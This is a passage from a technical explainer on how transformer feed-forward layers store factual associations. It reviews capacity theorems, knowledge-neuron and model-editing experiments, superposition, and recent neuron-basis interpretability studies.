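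The formula can't support the hypothesis either. It gives every association its own slot, so it doesn't measure how much a layer gains when facts share slots. It also describes random keys, whereas training can move keys apart where confusing them would be harmful. Softmax performs poorly in feed-forward layers, which fits the hypothesis, but tiny outputs and weak gradients could also explain this.

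### Exponential capacity and its conditions

A classical Hopfield network of d neurons can store about 0.138d random patterns if small errors are allowed. With the energy function zⁿ, capacity grows like d^(n−1). Ramsauer and colleagues proved that capacity grows exponentially with d in the softmax version.

Their theorem concerns patterns drawn at random from a sphere of radius K√(d−1). A pattern counts as stored if it has a surrounding region in which every starting point leads to the same resting point, and if these regions don't overlap. With probability at least 1 − p, the network can store at least

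√p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends on d, K, p and the sharpness β of the softmax. The theorem also requires c to be at least (2/√p)^(4/(d−1)).

Ramsauer and colleagues give two examples with β = 1 and p = 0.001. For K = 3 and d = 20, c is 3.15, and for K = 1 and d = 75, it is 1.37. The formula then guarantees only about 7 patterns in the first case and 11 in the second, fewer than the number of dimensions. But the guarantee grows exponentially with d, and for K = 3 and d = 64 it is about 1.7 million patterns.

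Attention normally uses a much less sharp softmax, with β = 1/√d. For d = 64 and keys of typical length 8 (K = 1), c is 1.15, but the theorem requires at least 1.30 at p = 0.001, so it guarantees nothing here. The exponential claim therefore doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary attention head. The theorem gives only a lower limit, though, so attention may still distinguish its keys.

In the theorem, every stored pattern is itself a key, so a million patterns need a million keys. The result is about how many keys can coexist before queries retrieve the wrong one, not how many facts fit into m slots. It also doesn't cover ReLU or values chosen independently of their keys.

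### Picking the right answer

A language model can tolerate a noise-to-signal ratio of 2 because it only has to give the right token the highest score, not recover a value exactly. In a ReLU layer with d = 4,096 and 16,384 random slots, the noise is 1.4 times as long as the signal, but it spreads over 4,096 dimensions. Along the direction of any one wrong token, the noise is typically about 2% of the signal, and even the largest of 100,000 such components would be only about 10%, so the right token still scores highest by a wide margin.

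Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, formalized this advantage in capacity theorems. They give each of N inputs x a random unit vector e_x, and each possible output y a random unit vector u_y. A model F stores the association from x to its correct output f(x) if F(e_x) has a larger dot product with u_{f(x)} than with any other output vector.

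The simplest model is a single matrix,

W = Σ_x u_{f(x)} e_xᵀ

The memory stores all N associations with high probability if d² is larger than N times a power of log N and no two inputs have the same answer. Recovering the output vectors exactly would limit the number to about d. The limit is also d if the vectors are perpendicular instead of random.

For a feed-forward layer with m slots, the corresponding condition is that md is larger than N times a power of log N, so the layer can hold about d associations per slot, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues also trained both kinds of memory and recorded the largest N at which accuracy was still 99%. This N grew with d² for the matrix and with md for the feed-forward layer, up to logarithmic factors.

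The proof shows how facts can outnumber slots. In its simplified form, the keys are random and the value of slot i is

v_i = (1/m) Σ_x h(k_i·e_x) u_{f(x)}

where h is a fixed polynomial of degree r. Every value is therefore a mixture of the answers to all N facts. When the layer receives e_x, the slots together produce approximately

Σ_{x′} (e_x·e_{x′})^r u_{f(x′)}

(The full proof uses a more complicated version.) The outer sum now runs over facts instead of slots, with coefficients as steep as those of a dense associative memory. Each slot responds to many unrelated inputs, yet the layer as a whole distinguishes the facts precisely, which counts against the supposed trade-off between precision and density.

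*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a more orderly design, with perpendicular vectors and three hidden units for every subject-answer pair, to keep its analysis simple. It notes that other vectors would permit a far smaller layer.

Nichani and colleagues extended their result to a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among unrelated tokens. With S subjects and R relations, there are S·R facts. The transformer can recall all of them if it has roughly that many attention parameters or roughly that many feed-forward parameters, and if its dimensions meet some further conditions, including an attention layer large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. In trained models, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total number of parameters, and attention parameters could replace feed-forward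 parameters.

No design can do much better, because any model that stores N random choices among M answers without error needs at least N·log₂M bits.

### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how close trained transformers come to this kind of limit. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace, and trained GPT-2-style models on their biographies. Each person accounts for about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They used each model's prediction errors on the names and attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

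When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The ratio held across many widths, depths and kinds of synthetic data. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each barely reduced the capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits more than halved it.

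A hidden unit in the smallest standard GPT-2 has 1,536 weights. At 2 bits each, its share of the capacity is 3,072 bits, enough for the attributes of about 65 people. This is an average over the whole model and doesn't mean that any unit contains 65 biographies.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this result with an estimate by Morris and others of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. That estimate comes from work that separates memorization from generalization, so the two numbers may not measure exactly the same thing.

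Allen-Zhu and Li also changed the feed-forward layers:

| Change to GPT-2 | 1,000 presentations | 100 presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers cut to a quarter of their width | No loss per parameter | Negligible loss |
| Feed-forward layers removed | No loss per parameter | More than 1.5 times lower |

With enough training, attention weights therefore store facts as efficiently as feed-forward weights. Feed-forward layers still add storage, because a GPT-2 block without one has only a third of its parameters and, at the same capacity per parameter, stores a third as much. For the same number of parameters, the advantage of feed-forward layers seems to be faster learning.

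The kind of feed-forward layer mattered in a similar way. After 100 presentations, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as Llama-style models, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to gating, which made training less stable. After 1,000 presentations, the difference had almost disappeared. Changing SiLU to GELU had no noticeable effect. A mixture of 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity after 1,000 presentations, although it used about an eleventh of its parameters for each token.

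These facts are random and evenly repeated, unlike real knowledge. When each useful fact was presented 100 times but seven-eighths of the training text described other random people, who rarely appeared more than once, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of each useful biography reduced the drop to a factor of 2. The same architecture can therefore store very different amounts depending on its training data.

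### Constructing the weights directly

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) examines what arrangement of weights lets a layer store facts this efficiently, by building such layers without training them. The construction starts from the fact that a value has d entries, but only about log V numbers are needed to identify one of V answers.

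The construction has two stages. First, a gated layer turns each key into a short code. Then a linear map expands the code into a vector of length d, close enough to the right answer that the right answer scores highest. Because the first stage also ends in a linear map, the two stages merge into one ordinary gated feed-forward layer.

The table compares the sizes needed to store F facts, ignoring constant factors. Here ρ measures how easily one can tell the answers' vectors apart.

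| Design | Parameters | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| One slot per fact | dF | F |
| Nichani and colleagues | F·log¹²V | F·log¹²V/d |
| Dugan and colleagues | F·log V/ρ² | F·log V/(ρ²d) |
| Theoretical minimum | F·log V | F·log V/d |

In experiments, the new construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the new construction. That gap shrank to a factor of about 4 when Dugan and colleagues trained the construction's two stages separately instead of calculating their weights.

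Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a simpler design in *MLPs are Hebbians*. Both sets of incoming weights are random, and the only activation function is the product of the two scores. Each slot's value is the sum of all the facts' answers, each weighted by the slot's coefficient for that fact's key. The layer then compares its input x with every stored key k_i approximately through (k_i·x)².

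For random keys and answers, they proved that the right answer beats every other by a margin of at least

1 − C·√(F·log F/(md))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal, and the other term limits the interference from the remaining facts. The margin is positive once md exceeds a constant times F·log F, which matches the minimum number of parameters up to a constant. With limited precision per weight, the total number of bits is higher by a logarithmic factor. Clustered keys or answers increase the interference and so require a larger layer. The most efficient variant, which fits its weights to the particular keys and answers by least squares, needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer.

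Inside a transformer, the margin needs to be clearly above zero. Garcia and colleagues placed one key among irrelevant tokens, so that attention had to find it and pass it to a frozen feed-forward layer. Attention passed on a slightly wrong query, and accuracy lagged when the margin was barely positive. The largest possible error in the query grew with the number of irrelevant tokens. F·log F parameters still suffice if this error stays within a certain bound. The formulas of Zhong and colleagues assume an exact query, which is optimistic.

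Dugan and colleagues found a related tradeoff between capacity and usability. Rescaling answer vectors that were hard to tell apart let their construction use up to 32 times fewer parameters. But the rescaling also made the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, and a transformer then had more trouble using the layer.

### Slots and facts as two ways to divide the same layer

Garcia and colleagues also show that one can rewrite a feed-forward layer as a memory with one entry per fact. Let φ(x) be the list of the layer's m coefficients for input x. Take F inputs x_i with outputs y_i, and let A be the average of the matrices φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ. If A is invertible, which requires at least m inputs, then for every z

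FFN(z) = (1/F) Σ_i [φ(x_i)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(z)] y_i

The identity is exact, but it holds for any suitable set of inputs, including ones that never occurred in training. So, like the sum over slots, it can't show which facts a layer has learned.

The attention form gives m slots and, with assumptions about the keys, an estimate of how much the slots interfere. The exponential capacity theorem also requires an exponential, a sharp enough softmax and a separate key for every pattern. A single matrix can also store close to one fact per parameter, up to logarithmic factors, so storage at that rate doesn't depend on the attention form. It does require weights that combine many facts in the same parameters. The constructions prove that such weights exist for feed-forward layers, and the biography experiments show that training can find weights with comparable efficiency if each fact is repeated enough times.

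## Does one slot hold one fact?

A layer can store facts efficiently by spreading each one over all its slots, but the constructions that prove this don't show that trained models do it. In the simplest version of the memory picture, each fact has its own slot. One slot's key would match questions about the director of *Blade Runner*, for example, and its value would add "Ridley Scott" to the output. If this version is right, deleting a slot should lose one fact and little else, changing its value should change the answer however the question is phrased, and adding a slot should add a fact. A single slot should also usually determine what an unmodified layer predicts.

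### How many slots contribute to one prediction

Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 sentence beginnings from held-out Wikipedia text through their 16-layer model. A typical one activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 slots in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. To find a slot's top token, they multiplied its value by the model's output matrix and took the token with the highest score. They found the top token for the whole layer's output the same way. In every layer, for at least 68% of the examples, the output's top token was not the top token of any single slot.

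A sum of value vectors can favor a token that none of the vectors favors on its own. Suppose one vector gives London a score of 3, Paris 2 and Rome 0, while another gives London 0, Paris 2 and Rome 3. The first alone would predict London, and the second would predict Rome. If both have a coefficient of 1, their sum gives Paris a score of 4 and London and Rome 3 each.

The 68% partly reflects the size of the vocabulary, which has about 270,000 tokens. A layer's 4,096 slots can favor at most 4,096 different tokens, so for most tokens, no slot in the layer could agree with an output that favored that token. But this limit is also a problem for the idea that one slot holds one fact, because a layer whose output favors an uncommon name will usually have to combine several slots to produce it.

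When a slot and the layer did predict the same token, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of the examples, and the text so far was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single slots may "cache" very common patterns. A stock phrase therefore seems more likely to have its own slot than a fact such as who directed a film.

Mixing also occurs between layers, when the feed-forward output is added to the residual stream. In most examples, this left the stream's top token unchanged. When the top token did change, the new one was usually a third token, a compromise between the stream's previous top token and the feed-forward layer's. It was rarely the feed-forward layer's top token itself.

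### Switching off "knowledge neurons"

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the slots that hold particular facts. They had a BERT model with 12 layers of 3,072 slots each fill in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their data covered 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, such as capitals and birthplaces, with about nine phrasings for each kind.

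For a slot whose coefficient is c, let P(z) be the probability that BERT gives the correct answer when one sets the coefficient to z and leaves the rest of the model alone. Dai and colleagues scored each slot by

c ∫₀¹ P′(αc) dα

and estimated the integral in 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact value is P(c) − P(0), the drop in probability from switching off that one slot. They kept the slots that scored at least 20% of the highest score and discarded those that only a few phrasings had in common. They called the remaining hidden units knowledge neurons.

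The table compares these slots with slots that the same procedure chose by the size of their coefficients.

| | Chosen by effect on the answer | Chosen by coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Slots per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Slots in common, two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Slots in common, two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Probability of correct answer, slots switched off | −29.03% | −1.47% |
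| Probability of correct answer, coefficients doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The figure of about four slots per fact is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their cutoff until the average fell between two and five. The size of the drop in probability is more informative than the drop itself, which was expected because the score measures it. With a drop of 29%, the model keeps most of its confidence in a fact after losing the slots that matter most to that fact. A probability of 0.50, for example, would fall to about 0.36, which may still be the highest of any word.

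Different facts also share slots. Two facts of the same kind have more than a quarter of their slots in common, which suggests that some slots respond to the kind of question. Dai and colleagues used this to erase whole kinds of facts. They took the 20 slots that came up most often for a relation and set their values to zero. When they did this for birthplaces, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on birthplaces but by only 1.1% on other kinds of facts. For the other three relations, perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation and by 4% to 10% on other kinds of facts. A perplexity of 1,450 means that the model predicted birthplaces poorly even before the erasure, so the erased slots may only have made place names more likely in general.

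The same search also finds slots for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran it on sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", with "those" blanked out. The search returned the same BERT slot for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". It returned another slot for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of the nouns paired with "that".

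Switching off the plural slot made other plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which weren't used in the search. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that occurs more often with plural nouns but can also go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the slot encodes which words tend to occur together rather than the rule of grammar. Switching off these slots changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

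By the same measures, facts and grammar were similarly concentrated in a few slots, in the same upper layers. The search therefore finds places where a small change shifts the probabilities, whether or not the prediction depends on a fact.

Deletion experiments need to measure the effect on both the target fact and other facts, because a method can look precise when deleting its slots changes very little. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for slots tied to particular facts in a model that handles both images and text. In the paper's comparison, an earlier method preserved other knowledge best but suppressed the target less, so the slots it chose probably had little to do with any particular fact.

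### Changing the answer

If a slot's value holds the answer, one should be able to overwrite it. To replace an answer with vector t by one with vector t′, Dai and colleagues changed the value v of each of a fact's slots to

v − t + 8t′

The test of this edit covered ten facts of each kind and excluded slots that many facts of the same kind used. The edit changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended answer in 34.4%. The same edit to randomly chosen slots changed 4.7% of the answers and never produced the intended one.

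This shows that the chosen slots are active for the question and that their values can reach the output, but not that they held the old answer. Eight copies of the new answer could outweigh whatever was there before. Random slots are a weak control because many will be nearly inactive for the question, so other strongly active slots would have been better. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the knowledge-neuron method succeeded in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases on two other data sets and with other models.

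Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a more successful editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, can change every slot in a layer at once. It adds a matrix of the form abᵀ to W₂ in one of the middle layers, which changes the value of slot i by b_i·a. All the values can move along the same direction, by different amounts, so the edit depends on the pattern of coefficients across the layer. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, ROME changed the answer to the original question in 96% to 100% of cases for both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B.

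After an edit, the new answer often depends on the wording of the prompt. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer". The edited model still recommended a dentist when the prompt said "tooth pain" instead of "toothache". After they edited the model to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". On larger sets of facts, the editing method ROME scored much lower on synonyms and reversed questions than on the original questions.

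The failure to reverse the fact is expected of a key-value memory, because a slot with a separate key and value recalls in only one direction, though the failure may still be a reason not to call the contents knowledge. The toothache example counts more directly against the one-slot picture, because if one slot held the fact, the edit should carry over to other phrasings. The one-slot picture could still be right if "tooth pain" produces a query too different from "toothache" to match the same key, but then the model needs several slots for what a person would regard as one fact.

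Edits are even less reliable for the consequences of a fact. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also name Boston, not Dublin, as the city where they studied. Niu and colleagues cite a success rate of about 50% on such questions, compared with about 90% on simple rephrasings. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that an explanation of factual recall must include attention and the interaction between layers.

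One can also edit a slot's key, which determines which inputs activate the slot, instead of its value, which determines what the slot adds for all of those inputs. In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers* (2024), Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared updates to the keys (W₁) with updates to the values (W₂) and generally got better results from the keys. This fits poorly with the idea that a fact is an answer stored in a value, where it can be overwritten. The model may already have values that can produce the new answer, in which case an edit only needs to change when they are active.

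### Adding a slot

Adding a slot works roughly as the memory picture predicts. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) corrects a model's mistakes by adding hidden units to its last feed-forward layer, in the simplest case one per mistake, and training only those units. The method corrected up to thousands of mistakes one after another with little effect on unrelated inputs.

A new slot can correct a mistake without changing the other slots' coefficients. Suppose the input that caused the mistake has length 1 and points in the direction q. A new ReLU slot with the key 10q and a bias of −9 has a coefficient of 1 for that input. For another input of length 1 whose cosine with q is 0.95, perhaps a rephrasing, the coefficient is 0.5. If the cosine is below 0.9, the coefficient is zero. The bias determines how far the correction carries over, and a rephrasing with a cosine of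 0.85 would not get it.

The experiment shows that one slot can hold a fact if someone puts it there. It leaves open how ordinary training stores facts, because a hidden unit can be added to any two-layer network in the same way. In the memory layers that Lin and colleagues finetuned, a newly learned fact typically involved a hundred slots or more.

### How slots can share facts

A memory can fail the tests of deletion and change and still answer every question correctly. Take four slots, A, B, C and D, and six facts, one for each pair of slots. A question about fact AB activates slots A and B with coefficients of 1 and leaves the other two off. Let each slot's value be the sum of the answers to the three facts that use it, and let the six answer vectors be perpendicular and of length 1. For the question about AB, the layer's output gives the answers these scores:

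| AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The right answer wins, and by symmetry the same is true for all six questions. Yet each slot gives equal support to the three answers that share it. Deleting slot A leaves the right answer to each of questions AB, AC and AD tied with two wrong ones, so it damages three facts without completely removing any of them. Changing the value of slot A also affects all three.

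This is a small case of superposition, with six facts spread over four units. It works only if few features are present at once. If an input activates AB and CD together, all four slots are on and all six answers get a score of 2. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same dependence in a small network with 30 units for 400 features. When many features were present at once, the network represented 30 of them with one unit each and left out the rest. As features became rarer, it fit four features into three units, then three into two, then two into one.

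The unnormalized sum helps because one slot's coefficient doesn't reduce another's, so a ReLU layer can add up weak evidence from hundreds of slots. Suppose the question about AB gives slot A a score of 10 and slot B a score of 8, with the other two far below zero. With ReLU, the right answer gets 18 and the runners-up get 10, a lead of 44% of the winning score. Softmax turns the same scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the lead shrinks to 12%. If slot B scores only 5, the lead is 33% with ReLU and 0.7% with softmax. Softmax still allows superposition, and equal scores would give the same lead as ReLU, but as the gap between scores grows, it soon gives almost all the weight to the best match.

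Superposition became the main argument against studying single hidden units. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers who accept this argument often use a sparse autoencoder instead, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

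### Slots compared with sparse autoencoders

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025) tests whether the extra network is worth using. It treats each slot's coefficient as a feature and applies a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Top ten" keeps only the ten largest coefficients, and the transcoder is a sparse imitation of the layer. Higher is better in every row.

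| Test | Slots | Top ten | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Separating two correlated concepts | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Reproducing the original layer | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |

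The slots come close to the autoencoder on the first two tests, but so does a model with random weights, so scores on these tests depend little on what a model has learned. The slots together reproduce the layer's output exactly because they make up the layer. With only the ten largest coefficients, they are as easy to describe as the autoencoder's features, but those ten explain just 16% of the variance in the output.

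In another test, similar to editing a fact, the goal is to change one property of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. Neither slots nor autoencoder features gave much control over single facts. On a scale where 1 would mean that every edit succeeded, slots scored 0.012 and autoencoder features scored 0.002. Both left the other properties unchanged more than 95% of the time, but this is expected when edits rarely succeed.

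One of the researchers also read the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly, without knowing where the feature came from, and found no clear pattern for 36 of 50 slots, 35 of 50 autoencoder features and 23 of 50 transcoder features. "Nearly as interpretable" here means that most slots and most autoencoder features had no clear pattern. The graduate students who read passages for Geva and colleagues found at least one pattern for each of 160 slots, but under a more lenient rule, which required a pattern to occur in only three of 25 passages. The average slot had 3.6 patterns. One slot responded to text ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or the news media.

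The slots and the transcoder features may also describe different things. For 41% of the slots, no transcoder feature had an output vector with a cosine of 0.3 or more to the slot's value, and only 5.7% had a match above 0.9. The transcoder may have split slots into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the original layer doesn't use. The study's results don't show which.

### Does a slot have one meaning?

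A fact can be spread across several slots even when each slot has a single meaning. Suppose one slot responds to Ireland and adds Dublin and Cork, while another responds to questions about capitals and adds Dublin and Paris. Each slot's role is easy to describe. Neither slot alone singles out Dublin as the capital of Ireland, but together they give Dublin twice the score of Cork or Paris. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with four slots, except that here the slots group related facts.

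*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most real hidden units are of this readable kind. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the case for superposition. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a gated unit's coefficient, so a slot adds its value at one pole and subtracts it at the other. A slot with two clear poles may therefore have two jobs, so the 90% estimate does not apply directly to whole slots.

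Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit that detects one pattern comes to detect neighboring patterns during training. One unit first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

His main evidence against superposition comes from image models. He retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and data. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret before retraining, and at least 99% were afterwards. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a unit might cover all kinds of cars instead of one kind. Superposition would predict units that combine unrelated things for lack of room, but he did not find any.

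The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and on which of the weaker activations are included. A unit for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks no single score matters much.

In a companion study from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They grouped each unit's activations by which earlier units had driven them and which later units used the output. Most units had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given short written descriptions of the units, another model could distinguish passages that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept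 that some units combine unrelated meanings.

Anthropic's research program produced a similar result in November 2026, three years after making its case against neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates each hidden unit and what the unit adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

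In one of their examples, a slot in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" to both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at its inputs would think the slot mixes computer security and the Bible, but its output has one simple meaning. The slot's coefficients are negative in these cases, so someone who read its value without the sign would think it suppresses "John".

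These results conflict less with the readings of Gemma's slots than they seem to, because the studies used different methods and models. The Gemma study showed one reader ten texts per slot and looked only at positive coefficients. The 2026 studies also traced how the slots affected the output and used AI agents to test descriptions. No study has yet applied both procedures to the same slots, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the methods.

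### Does a fact have one slot?

The recent studies that find readable slots agree with the older evidence on this question. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many hidden units. Most of those units represent concepts related to the fact, so one can still read how the model recalls it. Conversely, the "John" slot serves two facts that share only the name.

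Deleting even a readable slot therefore would not remove just one fact. Removing the "John" slot would weaken the answers about both the Gospel and the software, and other slots might still supply either answer.

Groups of slots can pass a deletion test, though for operations instead of facts. In *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on an artificial task in which the input determines whether to compute a sum or a maximum. They found separate groups of hidden units for the two operations. Removing either group damaged its own operation and spared the other. Other, more general units directed the input to the right group. Despite the paper's title, these slots seem to carry out steps of a computation more than they store associations. In DistilBERT, a small language model, Rahman and colleagues found units that specialized in categories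 such as nouns and verbs, which are much broader than facts.

The number of slots a prediction needs depends on what is counted. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces which parts of a model produce a given output and finds that the output can be explained as sparsely by hidden units as by sparse autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of units in the experts the router chose for each token, leaving 320 of 4,096. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

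*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, extended this test to 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the units each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families. In the model that Goodfire tested, the original rule left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the rule keeps about 18% of the active units, though a better way of ranking them reduces this to 12%.

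These counts cover everything a model does to predict a token, including grammar and style, so they don't measure how many slots each fact uses. They do show that a sparse layer can still use a very large number of slots. A few percent of a layer's slots would be far more than the one slot expected under the simplest memory picture.

With so many slots involved, a model that stops giving an answer may still contain the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined published models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A lower score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit found where the fact was stored, including in the 2021 knowledge-neuron experiments.

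## What difference does it make that the slots do not depend on the context?

Editing a feed-forward slot changes a model's behavior in every later text, because the slot is part of the weights. Attention's slots are temporary, and their number grows with the text, so practical models have a maximum length and discard tokens outside it, as Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*.

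| | Attention | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| What creates a slot | One token of the current text | Gradient descent on the training data |
| Number of slots | One more with every token | Fixed |
| Lifetime | Until the text ends or the token leaves the window | Until someone changes the weights |

The two memories also need different amounts of repetition. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, training had to repeat each fact many times to store it efficiently, whereas attention can use a name that has appeared only once in the context.

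Training also fixes the matrices W_K and W_V, but attention's slots change from text to text because they are computed by applying those matrices to residual stream vectors, which change with the text. A feed-forward layer depends on the text only through its query, the residual stream vector at one position. If two texts produce the same vector there, the layer's output is the same for both.

### Following one fact through the model

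Suppose a model has to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in". To keep things simple, treat each word as one token. Recall could then go as follows:

1. At "Tower", attention fetches information about "Eiffel". The token's initial vector is the same in "Eiffel Tower" and "Willis Tower", so this step needs context slots.
2. Still at "Tower", early feed-forward layers add related information, such as Paris, France and iron. Fixed slots are enough here because the query now identifies the subject.
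3. At "in", attention collects what the other words say about the question, namely that it asks for a location.
4. In later layers, attention at "in" puts weight on "Tower" and brings over "Paris". This again needs a context slot, whose value comes from the vector that step 2 enriched.
5. Later feed-forward layers at "in" may strengthen "Paris", using fixed slots.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found a sequence much like this in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), and stopped the last position from attending to certain earlier tokens in several neighboring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up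 to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, which fits the order of steps 3 and 4.

For step 2, they multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the output matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of these tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the output of early feed-forward layers to zero at that position cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Attention may still be essential for step 1, because they switched off only ten layers at a time, and attention in the other layers could still bring in the earlier tokens.

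For step 4, the researchers checked whether the top token of a layer's output at the last position was the model's answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer produced the answer in this way for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one feed-forward layer did for 31.3%. When attention produced the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention had selected it from many other attributes.

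Part of this selection comes from knowledge stored in the attention weights. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head's value and output matrices associated most strongly with one of the subject's tokens. So a fact can be stored permanently outside the feed-forward slots. All these measurements depend on projecting vectors through the model's output matrix, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

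Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models. In most GPT models, as in the earlier tests, early feed-forward layers mattered most at the subject's last token. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention layers at that token also sharply reduced the share of top tokens related to the subject. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models, and some DeepSeek models derived from them, store many facts in early attention layers.

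Another of their tests had a different result. They added noise to the subject, restored the correct vector at one point, and measured how much of the restoration's benefit disappeared when one kind of layer kept its noisy output. The table shows how much disappeared for the layers where the effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
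| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |

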